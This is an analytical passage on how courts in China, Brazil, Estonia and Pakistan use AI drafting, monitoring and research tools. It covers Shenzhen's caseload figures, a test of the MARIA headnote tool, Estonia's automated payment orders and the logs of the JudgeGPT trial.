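### Kunshan and Hangzhou

The Kunshan People's Court in eastern China seems to divide the work differently. Chinese state broadcaster CGTN's *How China leverages technology to empower the judiciary in the digital age* follows Judge Zhao Yating through a civil case involving a property management company. The court's assistant sorted the files, summarised the case and highlighted the key legal questions, including whether the company had met its duty to protect people's safety. After the hearing, Zhao generated more than 70% of the draft judgment with one click.

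She said that human judges still needed to work on the language and style, but that "the reasoning and outcome are highly satisfactory". A judge who had already told the software who should win would have little reason to praise the outcome, since she would have chosen it herself. Her remark makes more sense if the draft already included an outcome and she agreed with it. Kunshan would then be using a draft-first order, in which the model proposes the result and the judge can veto it.

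This is an inference from one quotation. Zhao may have reached a firm view during the hearing and been pleased that the draft matched it, or she may have entered a decision that CGTN did not mention. The simplest way to find out would be to ask whether the drafting button works before the judge enters a result.

The 70% figure is a poor measure of how much the software contributed to the decision. Much of a judgment consists of names, claims and procedural history, so software could write most of the text without addressing the dispute. It could also write just the one paragraph that decides the case. More importantly, the Kunshan judge counted the reasoning and the outcome among the parts the software had done well.

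Leng (2025), in *AI technologies integrate into Chinese people's daily lives at an accelerating pace*, describes a third arrangement, in Hangzhou. The judge reads the case files and the platform's "in-depth analyses", then holds an online hearing. Twenty minutes later "a verdict is reached". The model drafts the judgment only after that, and the judge reviews and signs it. Leng does not say who reached the verdict, but it was presumably the judge, which would put Hangzhou close to Shenzhen. However, if the analyses already suggested who should win, a 20-minute hearing gave the judge little time to reach a different view.

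### What 744 cases per judge can show

Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024 and 261 more than the provincial average, according to *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026). The court presents this as a success for its AI system.

The size of the increase depends on the starting point. Zheng's figures work out to 495 cases per judge in 2024, which makes the increase 50%. But Newsgd, reporting in the year of the launch, put the city's caseload at nearly 600 per judge, and from 600 the increase is 24%. The two sources may have counted different cases or different judges.

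Early results raise a similar problem. From July to September 2024, Shenzhen's courts closed 31% more civil and commercial cases than a year earlier, while the monthly number per judge rose by 48.5%, from 33 to 49. If both figures cover the same cases, about 12% fewer judges were handling them, which would explain part of the rise per judge.

Even if the figure for the increase is accurate, it doesn't show that the software caused the increase, because there is no comparison group. The Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), its annual report to the national legislature, records that courts across China concluded 8.9% more cases in 2025 than in 2024. Shenzhen's lead over the rest of its province doesn't show that the software helped either, since its judges may have been ahead before they had the system. One would need to know how much the lead grew after they started using it.

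In 2025, Chinese courts also began registering disputes before trying to mediate them. Previously, they mediated first and registered only the disputes they failed to settle. The Supreme People's Court kept its national comparison fair by excluding successfully mediated disputes from both years. If Shenzhen did not do the same, its 2025 total would include disputes that its 2024 total left out.

None of these figures measures whether the rulings were right. The closest measure is the appeal rate, which the Legislative Council Secretariat says fell by 24% in Shenzhen, while the average case finished 38 days sooner. But the national appeal rate also fell in 2025, by 2.4 percentage points. A party may also accept a wrong ruling because an appeal costs too much or because nobody has noticed the mistake.

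The extra cases also leave less time for each one. Assuming 250 working days of eight hours, a judge with 495 cases a year has about four hours for each. With 744 cases, she has about two hours and forty minutes. Faster drafting accounts for roughly 55 of the 80 minutes lost. Unless judges worked longer hours, they also spent about 25 fewer minutes per case on other work, such as reading the file, hearing the parties or checking the draft, possibly because they could read files faster.

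Shenzhen's court says it will now introduce the system in dozens more cities. The authorities could study its effects by choosing at random which cities start first and comparing them with those still waiting. Experienced judges could then re-examine a sample of rulings from both groups without knowing which ones had involved the software.

### The Supreme People's Court's rules

The main national rules are the Supreme People's Court's *关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见* (2022), a set of opinions on regulating and strengthening the use of AI in courts. Under Article 5, AI may never replace a judge in deciding a case, however far the technology advances. Its output may serve only as a reference, and whoever decides the case is responsible for the decision. Users may decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time.

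The next articles sort the tools by purpose. The last column applies the three tests from the previous section.

| Article | Purpose | Examples | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Help with cases | Reviewing evidence, recommending statutes and similar cases, assisting with rulings in all types of case, drafting documents | Mostly preparatory, but assistance with a ruling can become adjudication |
| 9 | Help with routine work | Sorting electronic files, filling in case data, producing transcripts, separating simple cases from complex ones | Mostly clerical |
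| 10 | Help with managing courts | Warning that a ruling deviates from the norm, scanning for irregular conduct, flagging corruption risks | Supervision of the judge |

Like Brazil and the EU, China separates routine help from help with the case itself. But the Supreme People's Court encourages both, and wants AI support for the whole judicial process by 2030. The limit it sets on AI depends on who makes the ruling and is responsible for it, and very little on which tasks the software does. A judge who spends a minute on a generated judgment and signs it has taken responsibility for it, even if the outcome came from the model.

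The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025), a survey of AI in Chinese criminal justice, describes the opinions as a policy guideline rather than an enforceable regulation. The opinions do not specify whether courts must disclose their use of AI to the parties.

### Similar cases and deviation alerts

Similar-case recommendation automatically shows the judge the past rulings that most resemble the new case. The Supreme People's Court's separate guidance on such searches, quoted in *Leveraging Large Language Models* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2024), defines a similar case by its basic facts, disputed points and legal questions. Somebody has to identify these before the search. A program that classified Mrs Dunn's case as a dispute about defective roofing would find rulings on defective roofing, which might match that description well but not address the question in her case.

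In *AI for China's Courts*, Daniel Sprick, a researcher on Chinese law at the University of Cologne, cites an official report from 2023 in which over 97% of Chinese courts had automatic case recommendation and 91% had sentencing tools. These figures do not measure how often judges follow the tools' results.

A judge can ignore a list of similar cases more easily than an alert that her own ruling is an outlier. The high court of Jiangsu, the province that includes Kunshan, has a platform that predicts a sentence from the case file and compares it with the judge's actual sentence, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. The platform calculates a deviation ratio and issues a warning when the ratio passes a fixed threshold.

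Suppose the platform predicts a sentence of 36 months, measures deviation as a share of its prediction, and warns the judge when the deviation exceeds 20%. A judge who enters 48 months deviates by 33% and triggers the warning. If she lowers the sentence to 43 months, the deviation falls to 19% and the warning disappears, even if she has found nothing wrong with her reasons for 48. An auditor could look for such adjustments by checking whether unusually many sentences fall just inside the threshold.

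There is a serious case for alerts, because two people who commit the same offence in the same circumstances should receive similar sentences, and an outlier can reveal carelessness or a bribe. But an unusual ruling may also be a correct response to unusual facts. In *人工智能辅助司法裁判的现实可能与必要限度*, a study of AI assistance in Chinese courts, Shuai (2020) finds that these systems guide and supervise judges' decisions and have trouble with complex, high-profile and novel cases. A judge is most likely to have a good reason to depart from the usual result in those cases.

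### Whether a judge must explain a departure

If judges had to give reasons for ignoring an alert, they would be under pressure to follow it, because agreeing with the software would take less work than disagreeing. The Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinions contain no such duty. Its 2020 guidance on similar-case searches does require an explanation in one situation. If a party relies on one of the court's official "guiding cases", the judgment must state whether it follows that case and why. A software warning does not trigger this requirement, so neither document gives judges a general duty to justify departing from the software's recommendations, though a local court could add one.

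A judge may feel pressure even without a written duty. Article 10 classifies deviation warnings as a management tool, and Article 5 lets courts use AI output as a reference when they supervise judges, so an alert may reach a judge's superiors as well as the judge. It is also unclear whether her right to decline AI "assistance" lets her switch off software that monitors her.

Supervision of this kind is routine in China. The Supreme People's Court reports that court presidents and division heads reviewed 14.16 million cases in 2025, about 39% of all cases the courts concluded. The court is also building a single national platform for case handling, which it says moves management from supervision after the event to warnings while a case is still open. A judge who plans to depart from the usual result may then have to explain herself to a superior before she rules, in a conversation the parties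 never hear about.

Papagianneas, describing the same development from the outside, explains that the public database of judgments supplies the data for recommending cases and for setting the benchmarks used in automatic monitoring. He also cites Björn Ahl and Sprick, who found that the database puts more pressure on individual judges and gives the highest court more control over lower ones. From 2021, courts published fewer judgments, especially in criminal and administrative law, so outsiders have an incomplete set of rulings for checking whether a benchmark is fair.

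An earlier official account described a system that does more than issue alerts. In *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, Chen reports on an article by the head of the Supreme People's Court's information centre and his colleagues, which said the system "alters perceived human errors" in verdicts. Correcting a misspelt name would be proofreading, but changing a prison sentence that the software classed as too short would be adjudication.

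### The Faxin model

In November 2024 the Supreme People's Court introduced its own language model, Faxin, developed by a laboratory at Tsinghua University and the company Modelbest. According to Sprick, its training data came from four legal databases, one of which holds almost 160 million judicial decisions. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that Shenzhen's system is built on the Supreme People's Court's model, with additions by the local court. Shenzhen launched its system five months before Faxin, so the local court must have had early access to the model or switched to it later.

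A shared model could make rulings more consistent across the country, but any blind spot in it could spread just as widely. The court has published little that would help assess this risk. Sprick could not establish how the court tested Faxin and found no results for the model on LawBench, a public test of Chinese legal models. Other models tested on LawBench predicted sentences remarkably well, but did much worse when they had to cite the right article of a law or apply it accurately. Newer models have probably narrowed that gap, but where it remains, a model can predict what courts usually do and still struggle to explain why the law requires it.

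The training also has a political aim. Faxin is marketed as having a "correct political orientation", and the 2022 opinions require developers to build "core socialist values" into judicial AI. A judge who accepts the model's suggested reasoning may therefore be accepting political preferences along with the law. Sprick thinks judges may find AI guidance especially attractive in politically sensitive cases, because following it seems to make them less responsible for the decision.

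### The official position in 2026

In March 2026 Zhang Jun, the president of the Supreme People's Court, told the national legislature that AI must keep its "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) called this a red line. Zhang's statement restates Article 5 and still provides no test for when AI does more than assist. Li Bin, a Beijing lawyer whose views Caixin summarises, wants detailed rules on how courts use AI and warns judges against relying on AI summaries alone. Liu Guixiang, a judge on the same court as Zhang, had earlier warned of bias and a lack of transparency, as Yoo reports in *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts* (2025).

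The official account of who signs the ruling and who takes the blame is believable. For Shenzhen, Liu and Li's work also supports the claim that judges decide before the model writes the reasons. But Zhang's statement about responsibility doesn't answer Sprick's objection about influence, because a judge can be fully responsible for a decision that a summary or an alert has changed. To learn how often this happens, researchers would need to know how judges intended to rule before they saw the output, and neither the court's statistics nor Sprick's analysis shows this.

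The latest rules deal with AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps themselves. Shenzhen's court issued guidelines for them in 2026 with Tsinghua University's Institute for Internet Justice and the Shenzhen Institute of Big Data (SRIBD). The court's system now uses several agents working together and has assisted in over 600,000 cases, according to SRIBD's *Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field*.

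The guidelines contain a "negative list" of four prohibitions. Courts may not delegate adjudicative or approval powers to an agent, give it data that has not been cleaned, anonymised and reviewed, let it use uncertified components, or bypass its safety controls. The first prohibition leaves open a difficult case, in which an agent reads the file, chooses the precedents and drafts a judgment with an outcome before the judge has formed a view. If she then clicks "approve", the court can say that it delegated nothing. The ban on bypassing safety controls may be more useful because it covers audit trails, which could show whether the judge decided before the agent wrote the draft.

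## Drafting tools in Brazil and automatic payment orders in Estonia

Brazilian courts use an approval step much like Shenzhen's. Software writes a draft, and a person edits and signs it. Estonia has automated the handling of uncontested debt claims, which is a much simpler task. A document prepared by software there can bind a debtor without a judge weighing the claim.

### The caseload behind Brazil's tools

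Brazil's courts took in more than 15 million new cases in the first half of 2025 and had about 79 million pending, according to the Portulans Institute (2025). The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which wrote the risk annex described earlier, oversees about 18,000 judges. The CNJ's *The Justice 4.0 Program* (2025) puts the 2023 caseload at 7,210 per judge. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Brazil* (2026), judges issue an average of nine final judgments per working day. At that rate, a judge working eight hours with no hearings would have 53 minutes for each judgment.

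The Superior Court of Justice (STJ), the highest court for most non-constitutional law, has far less time than that. The STJ's *Relatório do Presidente* (2026) reports 508,666 new cases and 781,783 decisions in 2025, for 33 justices. Split equally, that is about 23,700 decisions per justice, or about five minutes per decision over 250 eight-hour days. Other people must therefore do most of the reading and drafting, with or without AI.

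Herman Benjamin, the STJ's outgoing president, lists the court's own AI system among his achievements, alongside calling in 350 temporary judges. But he argues that only confining the court to cases of national importance would address the root of the problem. He is probably right, because even if software shortens the drafting, a justice with five minutes per decision still can't check much of what it writes.

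### MARIA at the Supreme Federal Court

The Supreme Federal Court, Brazil's constitutional court, launched its drafting tool MARIA in December 2024. Correio da Manhã (2024) reported three initial uses. MARIA drafts headnotes, the official summaries published with rulings. It drafts case reports, which recount a case's history, for two kinds of appeal. It also does a first analysis of *reclamações*, complaints that another court or authority has disregarded the Supreme Federal Court's rulings or powers.

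Burgos (2026), in *Inteligência artificial generativa e a redação de ementas no Supremo Tribunal Federal*, interviewed the official responsible for developing MARIA and tested its headnotes. The tool is an interface to Google's Gemini model, which the court has not trained on its own data. To produce a headnote, it works as follows:

1. A justice writes an opinion that decides the case.
2. MARIA sends Gemini the opinion, the case's catalogue data and a fixed set of instructions. It does not send the parties' filings or the case report.
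3. Gemini returns a draft with the sections the CNJ recommends: the case, the question, the reasons, and the result with any "thesis", the general rule that the ruling lays down.
4. Court staff and justices correct the draft before publication.

The decision therefore comes before the headnote. MARIA also had no chat function when Burgos described it, so a clerk could not ask it who should win, which is a stronger limit than a policy against asking.

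The developer told Burgos that MARIA's headnotes are long on purpose, because an editor can cut surplus text faster than write what is missing. This makes sense, since omissions don't show on the page. Burgos thinks the tool changes the clerk's job from writing a headnote to critically reviewing one, and he expects the review to take much less time, though he did not time anyone. Trimming a long draft may also distract an editor from checking whether each remaining sentence is true.

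The court's technical team tracks response times, generation errors and text quality, but has no measure of whether the headnotes are legally sound. When staff report problems, the team adjusts the instructions. Burgos suggests comparing the raw drafts with the published versions. The court could then calculate its *adoption rate*, the share of AI outputs that judges accept unchanged or nearly unchanged.

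### A test of 17 headnotes

Burgos took 17 constitutional rulings that the court published just before MARIA's launch, so people had written the headnotes without it. He had MARIA write new headnotes and graded both sets on ten criteria, using the justices' opinions as the reference. The table shows how many headnotes he graded fully adequate, overall and on some of the criteria.

| Criterion | Human headnotes (of 17) | MARIA's drafts (of 17) |
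|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the result | 13 | 14 |
| Correct account of the case, question and reasons | 11 | 12 |
| No invented facts or law | 17 | 16 |
| Thesis matches the opinion | 16 | 7 |
| Clear and concise | 13 | 3 |
| Overall | 9 | 2 |

MARIA scored poorly overall mainly because its drafts were wordy and put material in the wrong section. It stated the result and the reasons about as well as the human writers did. The one draft with invented material gave false dates for earlier rulings that the opinion had cited without dates. In another case, the human headnote repeated that of a related ruling and missed an issue that MARIA's draft included.

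The theses are more worrying. MARIA wrote a thesis in 15 of the 17 cases but did not take ten of them from the opinion. Only five of those ten captured the decision well enough. One case concerned substitute members of state audit courts, who are also called "auditors". The court held that they had no vote in the situation at issue. MARIA wrote that the voting right of substitute members did not extend to auditors, which suggests that substitute members do have a vote.

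Such an error in a headnote can't change the ruling, because the justice has already decided. But Brazilian lawyers often cite the headnote instead of the full ruling, and judges use headnotes to find precedents. If an editor missed the mistake, it could mislead a judge in a later case. So when a court asks whether a different output could change the outcome, it should also consider later cases if other courts will rely on the document.

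The results also varied between runs. Two of the cases had the same opinion, word for word, but MARIA gave five paragraphs of reasons for one and eight for the other, and the longer version left out two important precedents.

This test was small, with one grader and one type of case, and it covered what is probably MARIA's safest use. An opinion has one author, who has already chosen what matters, while the two sides in an appeal file disagree about what matters. MARIA's good fidelity scores are therefore weak evidence about its case reports, where it could leave out a one-sentence defence like Mrs Dunn's before anybody has ruled on it.

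### ASSIS and STJ Logos

The state court of Rio de Janeiro has a tool called ASSIS that can draft reports, decisions and whole judgments in a judge's style and answer the judge's questions about the case file. It uses GPT-4-based models and draws on documents from the electronic case file and the judge's own earlier decisions and reports. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice (2025) describes ASSIS, MARIA and similar systems as internal tools for judges, court staff and law clerks, so the first person to edit a draft may not be the judge.

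Imitating the judge's style saves editing, but it also removes a reminder that she did not write the draft, and she may feel she has already thought it through. Her past decisions may also influence the outcome the draft proposes. If she has ordered payment in nearly all her recent debt cases, a draft modelled on them may order payment again even when the new case has an unusual defence.

The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice does not report whether a judge must enter an outcome before ASSIS begins drafting, and Brazil's risk annex is ambiguous on that point.

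The STJ launched its own system, STJ Logos, in February 2025 and has trained over 1,000 staff to use it. The system drafts case reports and analyses whether appeals are admissible, meaning whether they meet the conditions for the court to hear them. The STJ stresses that the judge remains fully responsible for the decision and its reasons. Admissibility is more than a clerical matter, because a party whose appeal is inadmissible loses even if the lower court was wrong.

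### How many tools there are and how people use them

Counts of AI systems in Brazilian courts vary by source and by which courts were covered. Burgos cites a 2024 figure of 147 systems in Sinapses, the CNJ's national register. The CNJ's survey for 2024 found 178 initiatives, most of them for prediction or analysis. The courts filled in the survey form themselves, according to the CNJ's *Pesquisa Inteligência Artificial no Judiciário 2024* (2025). The CNJ's newer *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) found 157 projects in November 2025. It covered only 51 state, labour and federal courts, so the lower number does not show that courts are giving up their tools.

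In the November survey, 24 of the 51 courts used Google's Gemini and 21 used OpenAI's GPT models. Most had institutional licences, but 12 reported using personal accounts, half of which were free. In 23 courts, judges and staff had no formal guidance on using generative AI personally. Only 16 courts automatically logged its use in rulings.

IT staff completed 78% of the survey forms. They know which models a court pays for, but they probably don't know how much judges change a draft before signing it.

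A judge may not know that a draft came from a model. In an earlier CNJ survey, most respondents did not tell colleagues or superiors when they used generative AI, according to the Brazilian law firm Justen (2026). This weakens human review, because a judge who thinks a trusted clerk researched the precedents will check them differently than if she knew a chatbot had supplied them. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes a 2024 case in which a clerk used ChatGPT for a draft judgment without telling the judge. The draft contained invented case law, and the judge signed it.

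### The Estonian "robot judge"

In March 2019, *Wired* magazine reported that Estonia was designing a "robot judge". The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) called the article misleading and said that no such project, or even ambition, had existed in the public sector. It also said that the ministry was not developing AI to replace human judges in small claims or any other court procedure.

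The same statement did describe plans for extensive automation, including of procedural decisions "where possible". Its main example was the order for payment, a fast procedure for collecting debts. One department of one courthouse handled these orders, which made up around half of all Estonian civil cases. Court officials ran the procedure, while a computer system tracked the deadlines and generated and sent every document. Nobody had to sign the documents. The ministry thought the procedure could become fully automatic.

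Estonia had software that drafted the documents for half of its civil cases, but it never had a system that considered both sides of a dispute and decided the outcome.

### From application to enforceable order

The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026) describes the payment order procedure as semi-automated. It covers monetary claims of up to €8,000. The creditor must apply through e-File, the national online system for court documents, and the application goes to the Payment Order Department of the Pärnu County Court. Algorithms prepare the order from the information the parties supply. People still decide whether the court has jurisdiction and make sure the documents reach the debtor properly.

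Under Chapter 49 of Estonia's Code of Civil Procedure, the debtor receives the creditor's demand and can object to it before the court issues a payment order. If she objects in time, the creditor has to pursue the claim in ordinary proceedings instead. If she neither pays nor objects, the court issues the order, which the creditor can enforce like a judgment.

None of this needs a language model, yet a payment order has more legal effect than MARIA's output because the creditor can use it to collect the money. A headnote summarises a decision that a justice has already made, and even a draft judgment from ASSIS has no legal force until a judge signs it.

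Suppose that Harlow Roofing and Mrs Dunn were in Estonia, that the bill was €7,500, and that the firm applied after the time limit for its claim had run out. Checks on jurisdiction and service would not reveal that the claim was late. If Mrs Dunn ignores the letter, the firm gets its order and no one considers her defence, even though it is a good one. If she objects, the case leaves the automatic procedure and she can argue her defence before a judge.

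Under the three tests for sorting tasks, preparing the payment order counts as clerical work that needs a check, even though the order works like a judgment. A different output could change the outcome, but preparing the order requires no view of the merits. The questions are whether the claim fits the procedure, whether the debtor received it and whether she objected, and an official can check all of that quickly. The law treats the debtor's silence as enough to issue the order, so there is no adjudication for the software to take over.

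A debtor may stay silent because she owes the money, because the letter went to her old flat, or because she is ill or can't follow legal language, so her silence alone doesn't show that the claim is valid. In 2022, the ministry's system still relied partly on manual checks of debtors' addresses and contact details. These checks are worth a person's time because an order sent to the wrong address can bind someone who never had a chance to object. They can't help a debtor who received the letter but did not understand it.

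Estonia could also be more open with debtors. The court tells them their case is in an expedited procedure, but the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice found that the official description does not expressly say the initial decision is semi-automatic. A debtor who assumes that a judge has already examined the claim may think an objection is pointless.

### Salme and Krat

Estonian courts also use AI for two more familiar clerical tasks. One tool, Salme, transcribes hearings with a delay of a few seconds. Someone enters the participants beforehand so that it can recognise their voices, and clerks correct any errors in the transcript. Its reported accuracy is about 92%, but the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice does not explain how this was measured.

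The usual measure for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. If 92% means a word error rate of 8%, a 10,000-word hearing would produce 800 errors. A clerk who needed ten seconds to fix each one (an invented figure) would spend more than two hours on corrections.

The figure could also mean that 92% of sentences were entirely correct. If sentences average 15 words, the same hearing has about 667 sentences, and about 53 of them would contain a mistake. A court can't plan the clerks' work until it knows which measure the supplier used.

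Even the right measure would not show which errors matter. Word error rates also usually ignore who was speaking, so a transcript could be scored as 100% accurate and still attribute the debtor's admission to the creditor.

Krat removes personal data from judgments. Early versions misidentified names, addresses and personal identification numbers, and had trouble with indirect clues to a person's identity, so court staff had to review the results. The error rate later fell. A mistake can expose someone's personal information but can't change the ruling.

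### Draft decisions in the plan for 2024–2030

Estonia's courts intend to use AI for much more than transcripts. Their development plan for 2024 to 2030, as summarised by the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, has two phases and leaves final responsibility with judges. In the first phase, AI would handle translation, transcription, anonymisation and documents, and help with drafting and with calculating fees and claims. In the second, it would manage simpler procedures, analyse evidence, summarise materials and assist with legal research and draft decisions, especially in standardised cases.

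Villu Kõve, the chief justice of Estonia's Supreme Court, had made a narrower suggestion in 2020 that AI might handle some standard matters from start to finish if they involved no discretion, with people stepping in for disputes and appeals. Payment orders already work much this way. Analysing evidence is different, because evidence matters most when the parties disagree.

The plan was still at an early stage in March 2026. Estonian courts were then using AI mainly for support tasks such as transcription and translation, and were testing an assistant that summarises one document at a time. Viljar Peep, who manages judicial reform at the justice ministry, said in July 2025 that nobody really knew how legal professionals were using freely available AI tools. Some may therefore already be using them informally for drafting, as happens in Brazil.

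### Supervising the official or limiting the claim

Brazil's drafting tools can work on difficult cases because a person is supposed to catch their mistakes. That person has to check every draft, and the checking gets weaker as the caseload grows. It can also weaken over time. A clerk who rewrites half of each draft in January may be changing only the names by December, even though the rules and the software stay the same. This is *drift*, in which an assistant's use moves from clerical tasks towards adjudication without anyone deciding to allow it.

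E-File can automatically reject an application for €8,001, so Estonia's limit on claims holds even if no official is alert. An auditor can check every order against the limit, and the government has to change the limit openly if it wants to automate larger claims. The weakness is that debtors have to protect themselves by objecting, and those least able to object are often the ones who most need a judge to look at the claim.

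Brazil could not simply copy Estonia's automatic payment orders for the STJ, because parties appeal there to dispute a lower court's decision. The approach would suit uncontested debts better, and Brazilian courts already automate parts of debt collection. In Rio Grande do Norte, for example, a federal court uses software called SAAJUS to read tax claims, prepare the first order and send it for signature.

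Estonia will face the opposite problem in the second phase of its plan. Standardised cases may include contested disputes, even though the term suggests something like payment orders, and the only safeguard the plan names for those disputes is the judge's final responsibility. The courts could keep the stronger limit by allowing automatic drafts only while a claim is uncontested. Once a debtor objected, the judge would work from the parties' own documents and decide before seeing any draft.

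## Finding out what judges ask an assistant to do: the trial in Pakistan

Courts in Brazil and Estonia know little about how their judges and staff use AI tools. Researchers in Pakistan have better information because they built an assistant for trial judges and kept the logs. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports that judges mostly asked for information about the law. But in about a fifth of requests, they asked the software to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the ruling with little guidance from them.

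Pakistan had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024, about 82% of them in trial courts. It has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Some judges had already tried chatbots on their own. The Blavatnik School of Government (2026) mentions a 2023 injunction in Punjab and a juvenile bail case in which lower courts used AI for legal research.

### Three groups of judges

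The assistant is called JudgeGPT. The trial covered 1,559 volunteers, about half of the country's trial judges, in three groups.

| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| Generic training with the tool | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| Generic training only | 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

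Both courses had six lectures, five home assignments and a final project. In the targeted course, judges practised legal research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT. Elliott Ash, one of the researchers, warned them about bias and invented citations and taught them to check answers against the sources. The generic course covered legal research websites, machine learning and the biases of AI, but not how to use JudgeGPT.

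The groups are less comparable than they appear in the table. According to the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, the first 979 volunteers were split at random between getting the tool and course in early 2024 and getting them that September. All of them were in the targeted group. Only the remaining 580 judges could have been placed in any of the three groups, and 218 of those received targeted training. The judges who signed up first may have been keener on AI than those who signed up later.

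In the whole sample, targeted training raised the share of judges who said they often used generative AI by about 13 percentage points. When Mehmood and colleagues compared only the 218 later judges with the other two groups, the increase was about 8 points and no longer statistically significant, partly because the sample was smaller.

About 55% of the judges without JudgeGPT said they used AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore compares a court-built tool with whatever chatbots judges could find for themselves.

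### How JudgeGPT finds its sources

JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and has a library of 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes. It answers a request in five steps:

1. The developers have already cut each document into passages of roughly 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Neighbouring passages overlap by 128 tokens, which preserves some context at the edges.
2. The software turns the judge's request into search terms.
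3. A keyword formula called BM25 ranks the passages. A passage scores higher if it contains more of the search terms, especially rare ones.
4. The software adds the ten best passages to the request.
5. The model writes an answer with footnotes, which the judge can open to read the passages.

The footnotes make an invented case easier to catch. Ash argues that the way to fix hallucinations is to attach a search tool to the model, and that more intelligent models alone will not fix them. But Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), a reposted magazine article, points out that the researchers do not report how often JudgeGPT hallucinated.

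Genuine sources can still give a one-sided picture, as they did in Mrs Dunn's case. One judge asked for precedents for dismissing an application for an injunction, and a search for those words will tend to return passages about dismissal. A single passage may also state a rule but leave out the limits that the rest of the judgment puts on it.

### What the system prompt allows

A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives the model for every conversation. Judges could not see or edit JudgeGPT's prompt. In it, the researchers tell the model that it is helping a judge "in all of his/her work", and give research, summarising, drafting, translation and administrative tasks as examples. They also tell it to rely on current Pakistani law and the material it receives, and to cite only cases from that material.

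The published prompt does not forbid the model from proposing an outcome, assessing evidence or writing a judgment from the bare facts. Mehmood and colleagues describe the prompt as discouraging unsafe or inappropriate uses, but apart from the rule on citations, no wording clearly does so. A judge who asked JudgeGPT who should win was asking for help with her work, which the model was instructed to provide.

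The course and the judges' own caution therefore had to maintain the boundary. Pakistan's Supreme Court wants something firmer and recommended national guidelines under which courts would use AI "only as a facilitative tool", according to Dawn's *AI platforms such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek can enhance judicial efficiency*. The guidelines came out in April 2026, as CW Pakistan's *Pakistan’s National Judicial Policy Making Committee Issues National Guidelines* (2026) reports, two years after the first judges received JudgeGPT.

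### How the researchers classified the requests

Mehmood and colleagues had a language model read what judges typed in each conversation, without the chatbot's replies. The model labelled the tasks involved, such as translation or legal research, and chose one main intention for the whole conversation. The table gives the average shares for 805 judges, with each judge counted equally. The examples are shortened from the researchers' own.

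| Intention | What the judge wants | Example | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking information | An explanation of the law, without reference to a particular case | What is the time limit for a review application? | 54.8% |
| Substantive delegation | A decision, reasoning or ruling, with little input beyond the facts | Should the accused get bail in this smuggling case? | 18.1% |
| Judge-specified task | A text that carries out what the judge has already settled | Simplify this judgment for the parties | 17.2% |
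| Seeking feedback | Criticism of the judge's own draft or reasoning | Critically analyse my draft judgment | 3.8% |
| Unclear | Cannot be determined | A fragment of pasted text | 1.5% |

Mehmood and colleagues also report that nearly 60% of all prompts were requests for information, and about a fifth each were judge-specified tasks and delegation. The averages in the table add up to only about 95%, and they list an impossible maximum of 200% for one judge's share of information requests. The data therefore contain at least one error, though it probably doesn't change the general picture.

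*Substantive delegation* is a request that the assistant assess the right decision, supply the reasoning, or write a ruling without substantial input from the judge. In one logged request, a judge described two brothers' dispute over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" Requests for a decision in a specific case, which the researchers call "decision support", made up 7.8% of the average judge's use. This is less than half the share for substantive delegation, so many of the remaining delegation requests were probably for reasoning or a written ruling.

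The categories may undercount delegation. In a judge-specified task, the judge is supposed to have done all the intellectual work, and the researchers' instructions give the example "The defendant is acquitted. Draft the order." But this judge has given only the result. If the order needs reasons, the model has to supply them, which is part of adjudication. The researchers also count the request for precedents for dismissing an injunction application as seeking information, even though it already assumes an outcome.

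Other features of the data may inflate the figure. A judge who has already made up her mind may ask for a ruling without typing her decision, and the classifier would label the request as delegation. Some requests may not have concerned live cases. According to the trial's AEA RCT Registry entry, the logs include lectures and homework, and Mehmood and colleagues do not say that they removed either. Active users sent an average of 76 prompts in March 2024, when the first course began, but only 34 in June, so coursework may account for a good part of the early use.

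The researchers also report no human check of the intention labels, though they asked two lawyers to check a different measure, of the quality of opinions. Before a court relied on such a classifier for routine checks, people would need to label a sample of conversations themselves.

### How often a judge delegates

Judges with targeted training sent just over 200 prompts each in their first 40 weeks, or about five a week. If a fifth of those were delegation, the average judge delegated about once a week.

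That is probably too high, because the classifier labelled conversations, which averaged 2.8 prompts each, so 200 prompts make about 71 conversations. A fifth of those is 14, or one every three weeks.

The average judge in the trial decided about 115 cases a month, or more than 1,000 in 40 weeks. If each delegating request concerned a different real case, judges delegated in 1% to 4% of their cases. That share is small, but JudgeGPT had handled about 135,000 conversations by May 2026. If 18.1% of those were delegation, judges had delegated in about 24,000 conversations.

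Judges also varied widely. Delegation made up 12.5% of the median judge's conversations and all of at least one judge's. A court that looked only at the average could miss a judge who routinely asks the software how to rule.

### What targeted training changed

Targeted training greatly increased judges' use of the tool. After 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had logged in nearly 60 times and sent more than 200 prompts, while those with the tool and generic training had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because most of the targeted group had signed up earlier.

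The targeted course also led judges to use JudgeGPT more for improving and summarising text, and less for open legal questions. The course had advised this because a model is more likely to invent something when it answers an open question than when it works on a text the judge supplies.

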